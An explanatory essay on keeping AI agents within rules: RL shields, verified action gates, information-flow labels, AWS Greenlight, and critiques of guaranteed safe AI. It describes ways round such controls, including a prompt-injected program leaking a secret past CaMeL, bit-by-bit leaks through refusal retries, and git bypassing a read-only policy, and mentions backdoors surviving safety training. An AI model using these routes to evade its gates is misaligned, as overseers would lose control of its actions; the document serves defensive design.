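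The term "shield" comes from work on hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes attaching a small, reliable component, the shield, to a circuit too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. The traffic light's controller may respond to sensors, the time of day and the weather, but the shield needs only these three rules.

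An earlier approach enforced rules by halting a program that was about to break one. Bloem and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for a circuit that must produce an output at every step. Their shield has to correct a wrong output immediately, without knowing what comes next. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then signals green for both roads. The shield can give both roads red or leave only the farm road green. Both corrections obey the rules, but it is unclear which output a correct controller would have given, so the shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity. After a violation, the shield may depart from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row. If a second violation occurs during those steps, it switches to a fail-safe mode that still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes deviations from the controller's output.

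Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent tries actions partly to find out what they do, so it learns from a penalty for crashing only after it has crashed. Alshiekh and colleagues combined the rules with a model of the environment and solved the resulting game before training began.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, 0 to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The shield computed from these facts forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

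They also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no change in the agent's performance.

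Cars and tanks move continuously, so a finite list of states only approximates them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) instead describes the physics with differential equations and uses a theorem prover to prove safety. A tool then derives two tests from the proof to run during operation. One checks whether the proof covers a proposed action, and the other checks whether the last observed movement fits the equations. As long as the model is accurate, every state the agent reaches is safe. If a movement doesn't fit, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the agent try any action.

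Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control that must not hit the car in front. Their proof starts from the condition that the gap is at least v²/(2A), where v is the relative speed and A the strongest relative braking. This is the continuous version of the stopping condition above. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The ordinary learner crashed in 10,492 runs and the shielded one in none. But the shielded car followed the leader properly in only 473 runs and lost it in the other 12,375. The ordinary learner followed properly in only 72, so the shield did not cause the poor following. Both used a very simple learning method, and the proof covered only collisions.

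### Pre-shields, post-shields and fallback actions

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. With a pre-shield, the agent makes the final decision, but its learning algorithm must accept the list. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained and has no information about the shield.

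A post-shield usually needs a fallback action to replace any action it rejects. Suppose the vehicle is at d = 1 and v = 2, where only braking is safe, and the agent proposes to accelerate. If the shield only blocks that action, the vehicle continues at speed 2 and hits the wall, so the shield must apply the brakes instead.

The choice of fallback also affects learning. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. The shield chooses its own action only if the whole list is unsafe. In one of their grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best path. Agents that offered a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

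The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent's final policy may still include some unsafe actions even if the agent received a penalty for each correction. Without that penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid them.

A shield also needs a fallback for states outside the winning region, where no action is safe. The agent may have started in such a state, or the environment may have departed from the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the least risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) implement the second option in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. When no action meets the threshold, their software offers the agent only the least dangerous ones.

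### Shields that permit a small risk

Some environments have no winning region. A drone can't rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. Even if a sensor fails only once in a million readings, a safety game allows it to fail every time. Probabilistic shields instead use a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each action's outcomes, and permit actions whose risk is low enough.

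Let rₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For a safe state, r₀(s) = 0, and for h ≥ 1

rₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · rₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the minimum over the actions. The sum for a particular action is that action's risk, and the shield permits the action if its risk is at most ε. So the risk of an action includes what may happen later, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

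The survey's example is a delivery drone that flies from cell to cell near buildings while the wind pushes it off course. From one cell, flying east always hits a building, while flying north reaches a free cell with probability p and hits a building with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.95 and the drone can stay safe once it reaches the free cell, flying north has a risk of 0.05. A shield permits this action with ε = 0.05 but not with ε = 0.03.

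The horizon h is finite because any event with a fixed, nonzero chance of happening at each step will happen eventually. Without a time limit, a probabilistic shield would be almost as strict as an absolute one. Designers can set h to the mission length or battery life.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) describes an earlier design that uses a relative threshold. The shield blocks an action if it raises the probability of a violation by more than δ compared with the safest available action. The safest action is never blocked, so the agent always has at least one allowed action, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

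The survey demonstrates both kinds of shield with a drone that learns to deliver a package in a grid world. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for breaking the safety rule. In the first demonstration, the drone must avoid buildings and another drone. The shield is absolute and assumes that the other drone is trying to collide. On average over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded agent never had a collision and learned in a fraction of the time, probably because the shield already handled the hardest part of the task.

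The second demonstration has no other drone, but in each cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone in a particular direction. The horizon is 20 steps, and the thresholds ε are 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With ε = 0.00, it went all the way around, which took longer and earned less reward. The two shields that permitted some risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or the strictest one.

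Pranger and Könighofer report similar results on a slippery path beside lava. Their unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, while shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed only a few falls. All of these experiments use simulated grids simple enough to model exactly, so they show how a shield performs when its model is right.

### How permitted risks add up

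Even with a correct model, a drone behind a shield with ε = 0.05 can have more than a 5% chance of crashing over its whole flight, because the shield recalculates the risk at each step without counting the risks the drone has already taken. If the drone takes a 1% risk of crashing on each of 100 steps, its total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The third step carries a 10% risk whatever the agent does. Suppose the limit on total risk is 0.2. At the first step, the risky action leads to a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the agent then chooses the safe action at the second step, so the shield permits it. At the second step, the same calculation gives 0.19 again,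 so the shield permits the risky action there too. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the limit.

Researchers know about this problem and often accept it. The survey gives a similar example and calls the problem a clear downside, but still favors this kind of shield because methods that track past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation manageable.

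The obvious repair is to give the agent a risk budget. Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield that totals the risk the agent has taken beyond the unavoidable minimum. In the three-step example, the minimum is 0.1, so the budget is 0.1. The first risky action uses 0.09. The second would bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

But a budget fails when chance splits the future into branches. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, each room has a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5, which is allowed, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to fail. In any single run, the shield has information only about what the agent does in one room, not what it would have done in the other. If the shield permits the disastrous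 action in both rooms, it is unsafe, but if it blocks that action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can both make every agent safe and leave every safe agent unrestricted. Absolute shields do both, but that guarantee is lost once some risk is acceptable. The optimistic shield is unsafe because it permits disaster in both rooms. A "pessimistic" shield is safe because it assumes the worst about unseen branches, but in the experiments it blocked as much as an absolute shield.

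The practical solution is to add permissions gradually. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then considers, one at a time, choices that an agent has made or tried to make, taken from a log or from earlier episodes. It permits a choice only if the worst agent the shield would then allow would still stay within the limit. In the coin example, the shield permits whichever disastrous action comes up first and never permits the other. The shield has to wait until an episode ends before it adds anything. If it updated during an episode, it could permit the disastrous action in room 1 on runs that went there and the one in room 2 on the other runs, which would break the guarantee.

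These shields were tested on small simulated tasks. In one drone task with 1,859 states, a reward-seeking agent without a shield had a 24% chance of failure, above the 20% limit. A relative-threshold shield permitted everything and left the risk at 24%. An absolute shield cut the risk to zero but permitted only 21% of the agent's actions. Of the two new shields, the one built from logs permitted 66% with a risk of 20%, and the one that learned between episodes permitted 54% with a risk of 16%. For an agent that moved at random in the same task, neither new shield permitted more than the absolute one, so the improvement depends on the agent. The method also assumes complete knowledge of the model's probabilities.

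For agents that are still learning, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds safety information to the model's states and restricts the agent's actions as it trains in this larger model. The best policy in the larger model is also the best of all safe policies for the original task.

### Hidden states and large models

All these shields need the current state. If a sensor shows only that d is 2 or 3 while the vehicle moves at speed 2, the shield can permit only actions that are safe in both cases. Keeping the same speed is safe from d = 3 but not from d = 2, so the vehicle has to brake. In general, the shield has to track the set of states the system might be in, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that supervisory control is easy to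 compute when the supervisor observes everything but intractable in general when it doesn't. It is still possible to build cautious shields that permit only some of the safe actions, and according to the survey, these work on examples of moderate size.

Even with perfect observation, the model can be too large to analyze. The winning-region algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model, and Ramadge and Wonham noted that the number of states can increase exponentially with the number of components. In the payroll example, a network of 20 machines has 380 possible one-way connections, and so 2³⁸⁰ possible states, too many for any computer to list. According to the survey, the best methods can handle billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool is limited to small models because it stores every state explicitly.

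The main remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. The drone's shield doesn't need the temperature or the delivery address, and the simulated car's shield needed only the position of nearby walls. This can make the model much smaller, but the designer must recognise which details matter.

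## The case for a verified gate that binds any agent

Building a shield requires a model of the environment, which may be too large to analyze. Another line of work starts with the software that turns the agent's choices into effects, which is smaller. If that software can only carry out permitted actions, the agent's goals and capabilities don't matter. Moon and Varshney compare this with a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails.

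Proponents of a verified gate argue against relying on the agent because training, interpretability and monitoring all depend on properties of a model's learned behaviour that nobody can prove. They cite experiments in which planted bad behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer. A gate is ordinary code, so engineers can prove its properties.

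### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a gate of this sort could ever enforce. Schneider's monitor observes each step that a program is about to take, remembers the earlier steps, and can halt the program. It has no information about what the program would do later, or would have done with different inputs. This limits the rules it can enforce in three ways:

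- The monitor judges each run by itself, so the rule must be a condition on single runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad step through in the hope that a good one will follow.
- The monitor must be able to reject every bad run after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a monitor limited to watching and halting the agent can enforce only safety properties.

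One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, and any attempt to send a message in that state halts the program. In another example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing at all.

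Some safety properties also can't be enforced by halting the program. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a file" is a safety property, since a violation is evident after 60 seconds, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting works. Basin et al. (2012) later refined the result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham did for factories.

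Gates for agents usually refuse a call and let the agent try again. Schneider found that allowing retries does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. A monitor that can hold actions back and release them later can enforce more rules. For example, it can enforce "no goods leave without payment, in either order" by holding the goods until the money arrives. A monitor that can only halt would have to forbid sending the goods first, even if the buyer would have paid a moment later.

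The result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and that a rule fails if the person writing it misses one.

### Containment verification

Schneider's result concerns what a correct monitor could enforce, but a real monitor may have bugs. Moon and Varshney use a method they call containment verification to prove that the code of a particular gate enforces its policy.

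In the verified code, the agent is a method that returns an action and has no body. The verifier can use only the method's return type, so it must account for every value of that type. The type is a fixed list of kinds of action, each with its own arguments, such as Read(path) or Call(tool). The proof therefore covers a helpful agent, a broken one, and a hostile one that has studied the gate's source code.

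The gate turns each action into a boundary event, which stands for an external effect such as reading a file. If the gate rejects the action, the event is "no effect". The policy is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state before the step, the action, the event, and the state after it. An invariant is the special case that looks only at the states.

The proof compares two state machines. The abstract model is a short description of what a safe gate may do, with its own policy P. The concrete model describes what the real software does, including its bookkeeping, and Π is its policy. Each machine can respond to every action in every state. A relation R matches abstract states with concrete ones, and a relation Q does the same for events. The concrete model *refines* the abstract one if three conditions hold:

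1. R matches the two starting states.
2. Whenever R matches two states and the concrete model can take a step, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, after which Q matches the two events and R matches the two new states.
3. Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step satisfies P, the concrete step satisfies Π.

Suppose a gate should allow file reads only inside the folder /work. The abstract state could be the set of files read so far. The concrete state might hold an ordered log, a step counter and the name of the current task, and R matches the two when the log lists exactly the files in the set. Both models emit a read event and record the file if the agent asks for /work/plan.txt, and emit "no effect" if it asks for /etc/passwd. If a programmer mistakenly makes the gate open the file before testing its path, the concrete model has a step that reads /etc/passwd,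 with no matching step in the abstract model. Condition 2 then fails, and the verifier rejects the proof.

The soundness theorem has two premises. Every step of the abstract model must satisfy P whatever actions it receives, and the concrete model must refine the abstract one. Every step of the concrete model then satisfies Π, whatever the agent does.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps in a run of the concrete model, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The starting states match by condition 1. If the states match after n steps and the concrete model then takes a step on action aₙ, then by condition 2 the abstract model can take a step on the same action, after which the states match again. The concrete run therefore has an abstract counterpart with the same sequence of actions. Every step of that counterpart satisfies P, because the first premise covers all sequences of actions.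 By condition 3, every step of the concrete run then satisfies Π.

The induction in the first section assumed that the gate follows its rule. Here a computer checks that a detailed model of the gate's code follows that rule.

The theorem covers only events in the model, so Moon and Varshney add a corollary about the world. If effect exclusivity holds, meaning that no external effect bypasses the gate or its model, then every effect the agent causes obeys the policy. The proof does not establish effect exclusivity, so whoever deploys the agent has to ensure it, for instance by removing every other route to the network and the disk.

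### What Moon and Varshney verified, and what they still trust

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework that represents an agent's work as a graph and moves from node to node according to the actions the agent chooses. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiled the verified code to Python. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny rejects a faulty proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't reject a rule that is too weak. Checking each path through the graph took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds.

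The verified interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules: the agent may read only files inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled Python on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events.

These three rules are modest because the gate can check them using only the proposed action, its own settings and its step counter, without a model of the outside world. Moon and Varshney's framework also allows a rule like the payroll one, since Π may refer to the state. But the proof would not show whether the gate's copy of the network's connections was accurate.

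The method applies to rules about actions, their arguments, events and states. Moon and Varshney call these rules boundary-enforceable, and say they can address harms such as unauthorized network connections, irreversible payments, destructive file operations and tampering with monitoring systems. Rules about the truth or intent of a text don't qualify. The method can enforce "send email only to company addresses" but not "send no misleading email", which depends on what the words mean. For the same reason, a rule can restrict who receives messages, but it won't stop an agent from paraphrasing a trade secret in a message to an approved customer.

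After verification, people still have to trust:

- the policy, which may leave out something its author wanted;
- the relations R and Q, which connect the abstract model with the concrete one;
- effect exclusivity;
- the small piece of code that turns the language model's raw output into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The list does not include the agent, its prompts or its training. But the concrete model leaves out timing, concurrency, side channels and hardware faults, so the theorem applies to a model of the program, not exactly to the Python code that runs.

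Moon and Varshney argue that what remains does not get weaker as AI improves, since it concerns ordinary deterministic code. This is true of the proof but less clearly true of the assumptions, because a better agent could find a gap that no current agent would. They recommend running the gate inside a sandbox, which confines the whole process and limits the damage if something gets around the gate. However, they rank a sandbox at the weakest level of assurance, the kind that comes from testing. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went undiscovered for almost a decade. A deployed system therefore has a mathematical guarantee for actions that go through the gate and relies on ordinary security engineering for everything else.

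The guarantee also depends on how much the interface lets the agent do. If the agent can run any shell command, the gate can prove that it used the shell but very little about what the command did. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that designers should offer agents narrow interfaces. That is a real drawback, since many coding agents are so useful because they have a general shell.

### Verified tracking of secrets

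Schneider's result shows that a monitor cannot exactly enforce rules about information flow, such as the calendar assistant's duty not to let the reasons for busy slots influence its offers. But Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one, although this forbids some harmless runs.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) do this with LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from that value inherits the label. If a customer's balance is secret, a sentence the agent writes based on it is secret too, and the email tool can refuse to send it to a stranger. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove a form of noninterference, which means roughly that changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities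 of what an outsider can observe, except through whether the program finishes. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code.

A leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL is a good reason to want a proof here. CaMeL is a leading defence of this type and also tracks labels, but it has no comparable theorem. Suppose an attacker gets the agent to run a program that sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL's tracker adds labels only to assignments that run. When the balance is high, the second assignment doesn't run, so "rich" still counts as public although its value reveals this. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true.

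Refusals also leak information. When CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt, the surrounding code tries again, and whether the block occurred can depend on a secret. One refusal reveals only one bit, but the tracking doesn't cover the retry loop, so an attacker can repeat the process until they have the whole secret. Any gate that tells an agent why it refused a call might have a similar problem if the reason depends on something the agent shouldn't learn.

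On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in data, an agent built in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score, so the stricter rule does not always have to reduce task completion that much.

### Asking a solver about the whole policy

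A verified gate enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. A person can read three rules and see what they permit, but can't do the same for a company's hundreds of rules with exceptions. A logic solver can help. It takes a formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist, though on some formulas it stops without an answer.

Treat a policy as a formula that is true for the requests it permits. Suppose an agent can use a bug tracker through a web interface, where GET reads something, POST creates something and DELETE removes it. The old policy is

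Old(r): method = GET, or (method = POST and the path starts with /issues).

Somebody simplifies it to

New(r): method = GET, or the path starts with /issues.

Does the new policy permit any request that the old one forbade? The query to the solver is

New(r) and not Old(r).

A request that satisfies this can't be a GET, because Old permits every GET. Its path must then start with /issues, or New would forbid it. It also can't be a POST, because Old permits POST on those paths. That leaves requests such as DELETE /issues/17, and the solver returns one as a counterexample, showing that the simplified policy would let the agent delete bug reports.

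If the author adds "and method is GET or POST" to the second part of New, any request that satisfies the query would have to be a POST to a path that starts with /issues. Old permits those requests, so the query has no solution and the new policy is contained in the old one. The proof covers every possible path, which would be far too many to test one at a time. The opposite query, Old(r) and not New(r), finds requests that used to work and would now fail.

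Amazon Web Services (AWS) has long used automated reasoning to analyze access rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions two services that rely on it. IAM Access Analyzer determines who can reach a customer's resources, and S3 Block Public Access checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. The bucket check might test whether the policy permits any request from an unknown sender.

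OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, includes a policy prover and a gate. The gate is a supervisor, one for each sandbox, that checks outgoing requests against the policy. For some kinds of traffic, it can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys outside the sandbox and inserts them only after a request has passed the checks. This partly supports effect exclusivity, since an agent that finds another way to reach the service still doesn't have the key.

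The prover is a separate component that works out what a policy permits. It uses the Z3 solver to look for ways data could leave the sandbox and ways around a ban on writing. Suppose the policy allows only reads through a code-hosting site's web interface, but also lets the program git connect to the same site without having its requests inspected. An agent could then use git to upload code. Each permission looks reasonable alone, and to find the problem, the prover needs a correct description of what git can do.

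Proving a property of a policy happens once, before deployment, and covers all requests, so it can take seconds or minutes. At each call, the gate checks only that call by putting the request's actual values into the formula, which is quick and always gives an answer. Both steps are needed, because a proof that the policy forbids deletions doesn't stop requests that never reach the gate, and a gate that checks every call will still allow deletions if the policy permits them.

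### What AWS Greenlight proves

AWS combined the two jobs in Greenlight, which it released in preview at the start of December 2026. By default, Greenlight denies agents access to all tools and network destinations, and a team decides which ones to open. A language model drafts policies from the company's documents and logs, and people approve them. Approved policies run in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in an open-source sandbox called Strands Box. Both are outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit them.

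Before a policy takes effect, Greenlight looks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources that the agent isn't supposed to reach. According to Pogorelec, teams can also see which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. This lets them find rules that forbid too much, because legitimate work shows up among the blocked calls. A solver can find a rule that permits too much if somebody has stated what should be impossible.

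In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Frank Dickson points out that an earlier AWS product and an open-source Microsoft toolkit already enforced rules outside the agent. In his view, Greenlight is new because its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, its solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools, and it finds permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, likewise describes a search for risky combinations of access. Schneider's rule about files and messages deals with a simple case of this. An agent that may read customer records and post to an outside website can read the records and then post them.

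Suppose a company allows an agent to issue a refund only after an identity check has succeeded. The solver can look for any sequence of permitted calls that reaches a refund without a successful check. If none exists, the rule is proven for all sequences, including ones no tester would think of. The gateway then has to enforce the same policy at each call.

But according to Dickson's account of AWS's documentation, the analysis assumes that each tool's report is true. If the identity service wrongly returns "verified", the refund goes through and the proof remains valid. Greenlight also can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that fact, and a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. Some queries end without an answer. The permissions check covers only the gateway and runtime that the customer names. It doesn't confirm that the agent can't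 reach a different gateway, so it doesn't prove effect exclusivity for a customer with several gateways.

The publicity is less careful. AWS's Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*, describes this as a mathematical proof that an agent can't break its rules. That description is defensible if "its rules" means the formal policy, the calls pass through the gateway, and the tools report correctly. Most customers will probably take it to mean the company's rules as its staff understand them, and no solver can prove that an agent will follow those. Dickson says that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

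*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced Greenlight by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps. The figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Greenlight would prevent only some of these failures, because it can stop only errors that break a written rule. It would not stop an agent from booking the wrong flight within the travel budget, and after a block the agent must still find a correct action. If half of the errors broke a rule, and the agent recovered perfectly from every block, the success rate would rise to about 61%.

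Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, to treat the conditions attached to each "verified" result as a checklist, and to keep a person involved in anything irreversible until they trust the rules. No record from working systems is available yet to compare with Alibaba's. Delta Air Lines plans to use Greenlight to keep agents within airline policy, and LoanLogics, a mortgage-technology company, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from agencies, investors and banks.

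## The case against: a proof about a model does not cover the world

Greenlight's proofs assume that an identity service is right about whom it has verified. Other gates depend on similar assumptions, and sceptics of formal verification think most of the danger lies in those assumptions.

Critics mainly target a more ambitious programme than a gate for firewall rules. Its proponents call it guaranteed safe AI, and want to put three components between a powerful AI system and the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which anyone can check, that an output meets the specification according to the world model. A gate with an environment model and an invariant is a small version of this. Some advocates argued that proofs could stop an AI from ever lying,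 escaping or inventing a bioweapon, because even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible.

### What the Mars landing proof covered

A proof is a deduction from stated rules about symbols. It applies to a physical system only as far as the rules describe that system correctly.

Sceptics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input. The check was useful, but it did not cover the physical landing, or even what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to programming faults. Removing all those faults would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

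Similarly, nobody can prove that a driverless car won't crash. Engineers use formal methods on the car's internal models, but its sensors are noisy, and the software that interprets their readings was trained on examples and makes mistakes.

This objection defeats every unconditional guarantee about the world, including the one for the payroll database, since a technician may have plugged in a cable that is missing from the gate's model. A proof can still guarantee that an invariant holds if the model matches the world, but the value of that guarantee depends on the evidence for the match. In a network, that evidence can be good, because a checker can read the forwarding tables from the switches.

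### Harms that nobody can model

The evidence is much worse for the harms that people fear most. Sceptics argue that to decide whether a DNA sequence could harm people, a verifier would have to simulate a virus and a human body together, perhaps over years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which researchers chose because it is simpler than a human one.

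The simulation would also need data about its starting state. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contained roughly 57,000 cells and took up 1.4 petabytes.

More computing power wouldn't let a verifier check for misinformation, because nobody has an agreed formal definition of the harm. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's answer may end up in a private email or a political speech.

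Harm to other people's software is also hard to rule out. Proving that a program will never break anything else is much harder than proving that it does what its author wants. For example, an agent might send only ordinary queries to another company's database server, and one sequence of them could trigger a bug that nobody has found. To rule this out, the verifier would need an exact model of that server, bugs included, and of every other server the agent could reach.

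Agents that do routine office work have a milder version of the same problem. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a shield needs an environment model and a specification that a program can check, and that a language-model agent typically has neither. The water tank in the shielding experiments had a few known flow rates and two forbidden levels, but an agent that books travel uses websites whose behaviour nobody has formally described, and its instructions may be as vague as "find me something reasonable".

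Lin and colleagues regard estimates of the agent's uncertainty as a complement to shields, since the two catch different failures. But those estimates are not yet very good. In experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

Engineers can sometimes build the missing parts. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield for tool-using agents that uses formal rules translated from a written manual with a language model's help. Another language model matches names in the task and in the tools' results to the variables in those rules. The translation may be wrong, especially where the manual is ambiguous, and the matching could also introduce errors. The shield also checks only tool calls, so it could stop an airline agent from issuing a forbidden refund but not from promising one to a customer.

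### Models that overestimate the danger

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model doesn't have to be precise. As with a shield's model, it only has to allow everything that can really happen. With F(s, a) for the real outcomes of action a in state s, and M(s, a) for the modelled ones as before, the condition is

F(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a)

for every state and action that matters. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature.

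As with shields, a more cautious model makes the gate block more actions. Suppose an agent shares a $1,000 account with other people, and the balance must never be negative. If the model allows for the others spending up to $300 before the next check, the agent can spend $700. If it allows for $900, the agent can spend $100, and if it sets no limit on their spending, the agent can spend nothing. If the others actually spend $200, all three models are sound, but the last one is useless.

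Sceptics doubt that anyone can model human psychology cautiously enough to prevent harm without blocking too much. Almost any text might persuade some reader to do something harmful, so a verifier whose model included every such reaction would block nearly all text. Defenders have largely conceded this. They recommend the approach for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, rather than for chatbots.

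One proposal would limit manipulation without a model of the reader. If a proof shows that a task has exactly one acceptable answer, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. With seven acceptable answers it has eight options, or three bits. That leaves little room for a hidden message. The proposal could work for a scheduling problem with strict rules for breaking ties, but most writing and advice has no unique correct answer, and critics have asked how much valuable work would qualify.

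The two sides disagree more about biology. Defenders say a program could show, without simulating a whole body, that a virus can't infect people. It would compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and test whether any pair would let the virus in. This would also reject some useful sequences, including some gene therapies, but a cautious model is expected to do that.

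The computation would be far smaller, though still beyond current methods. But the argument assumes that a sequence is harmless if it can't enter cells this way. Sceptics mention one exception, in which somebody uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. F then contains an outcome that M lacks, so the proof no longer covers the harm.

Another defence avoids the biology. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and a gate would stop the synthesis machine from making any others. A sequence is either on the list or not, so a proof about the gate's software is feasible, and the main remaining task is to protect the machine from physical tampering. The design seems sensible, but it guarantees only that the machine makes listed sequences, and it relies on the board to judge whether those are safe. The board would also have to consider what somebody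 could build by joining listed sequences together.

### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

The sequence list illustrates a more general reply, that engineers can design systems to make proofs feasible instead of having to verify the world as they find it. Chip designers similarly follow rules that keep their circuits predictable. The AI that produces a design can be opaque, as long as it also supplies a proof. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the design if the proof is invalid.

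Some defenders add that physics already has complete laws for everyday phenomena, so everything on Earth can be modelled in principle. Critics answer that nobody could have used those laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes under high pressure, and that engineers' models depend on measurements at every level. Both could be right, but a gate needs a model it can compute with, and a complete theory of particles doesn't provide one for a hospital or a stock market.

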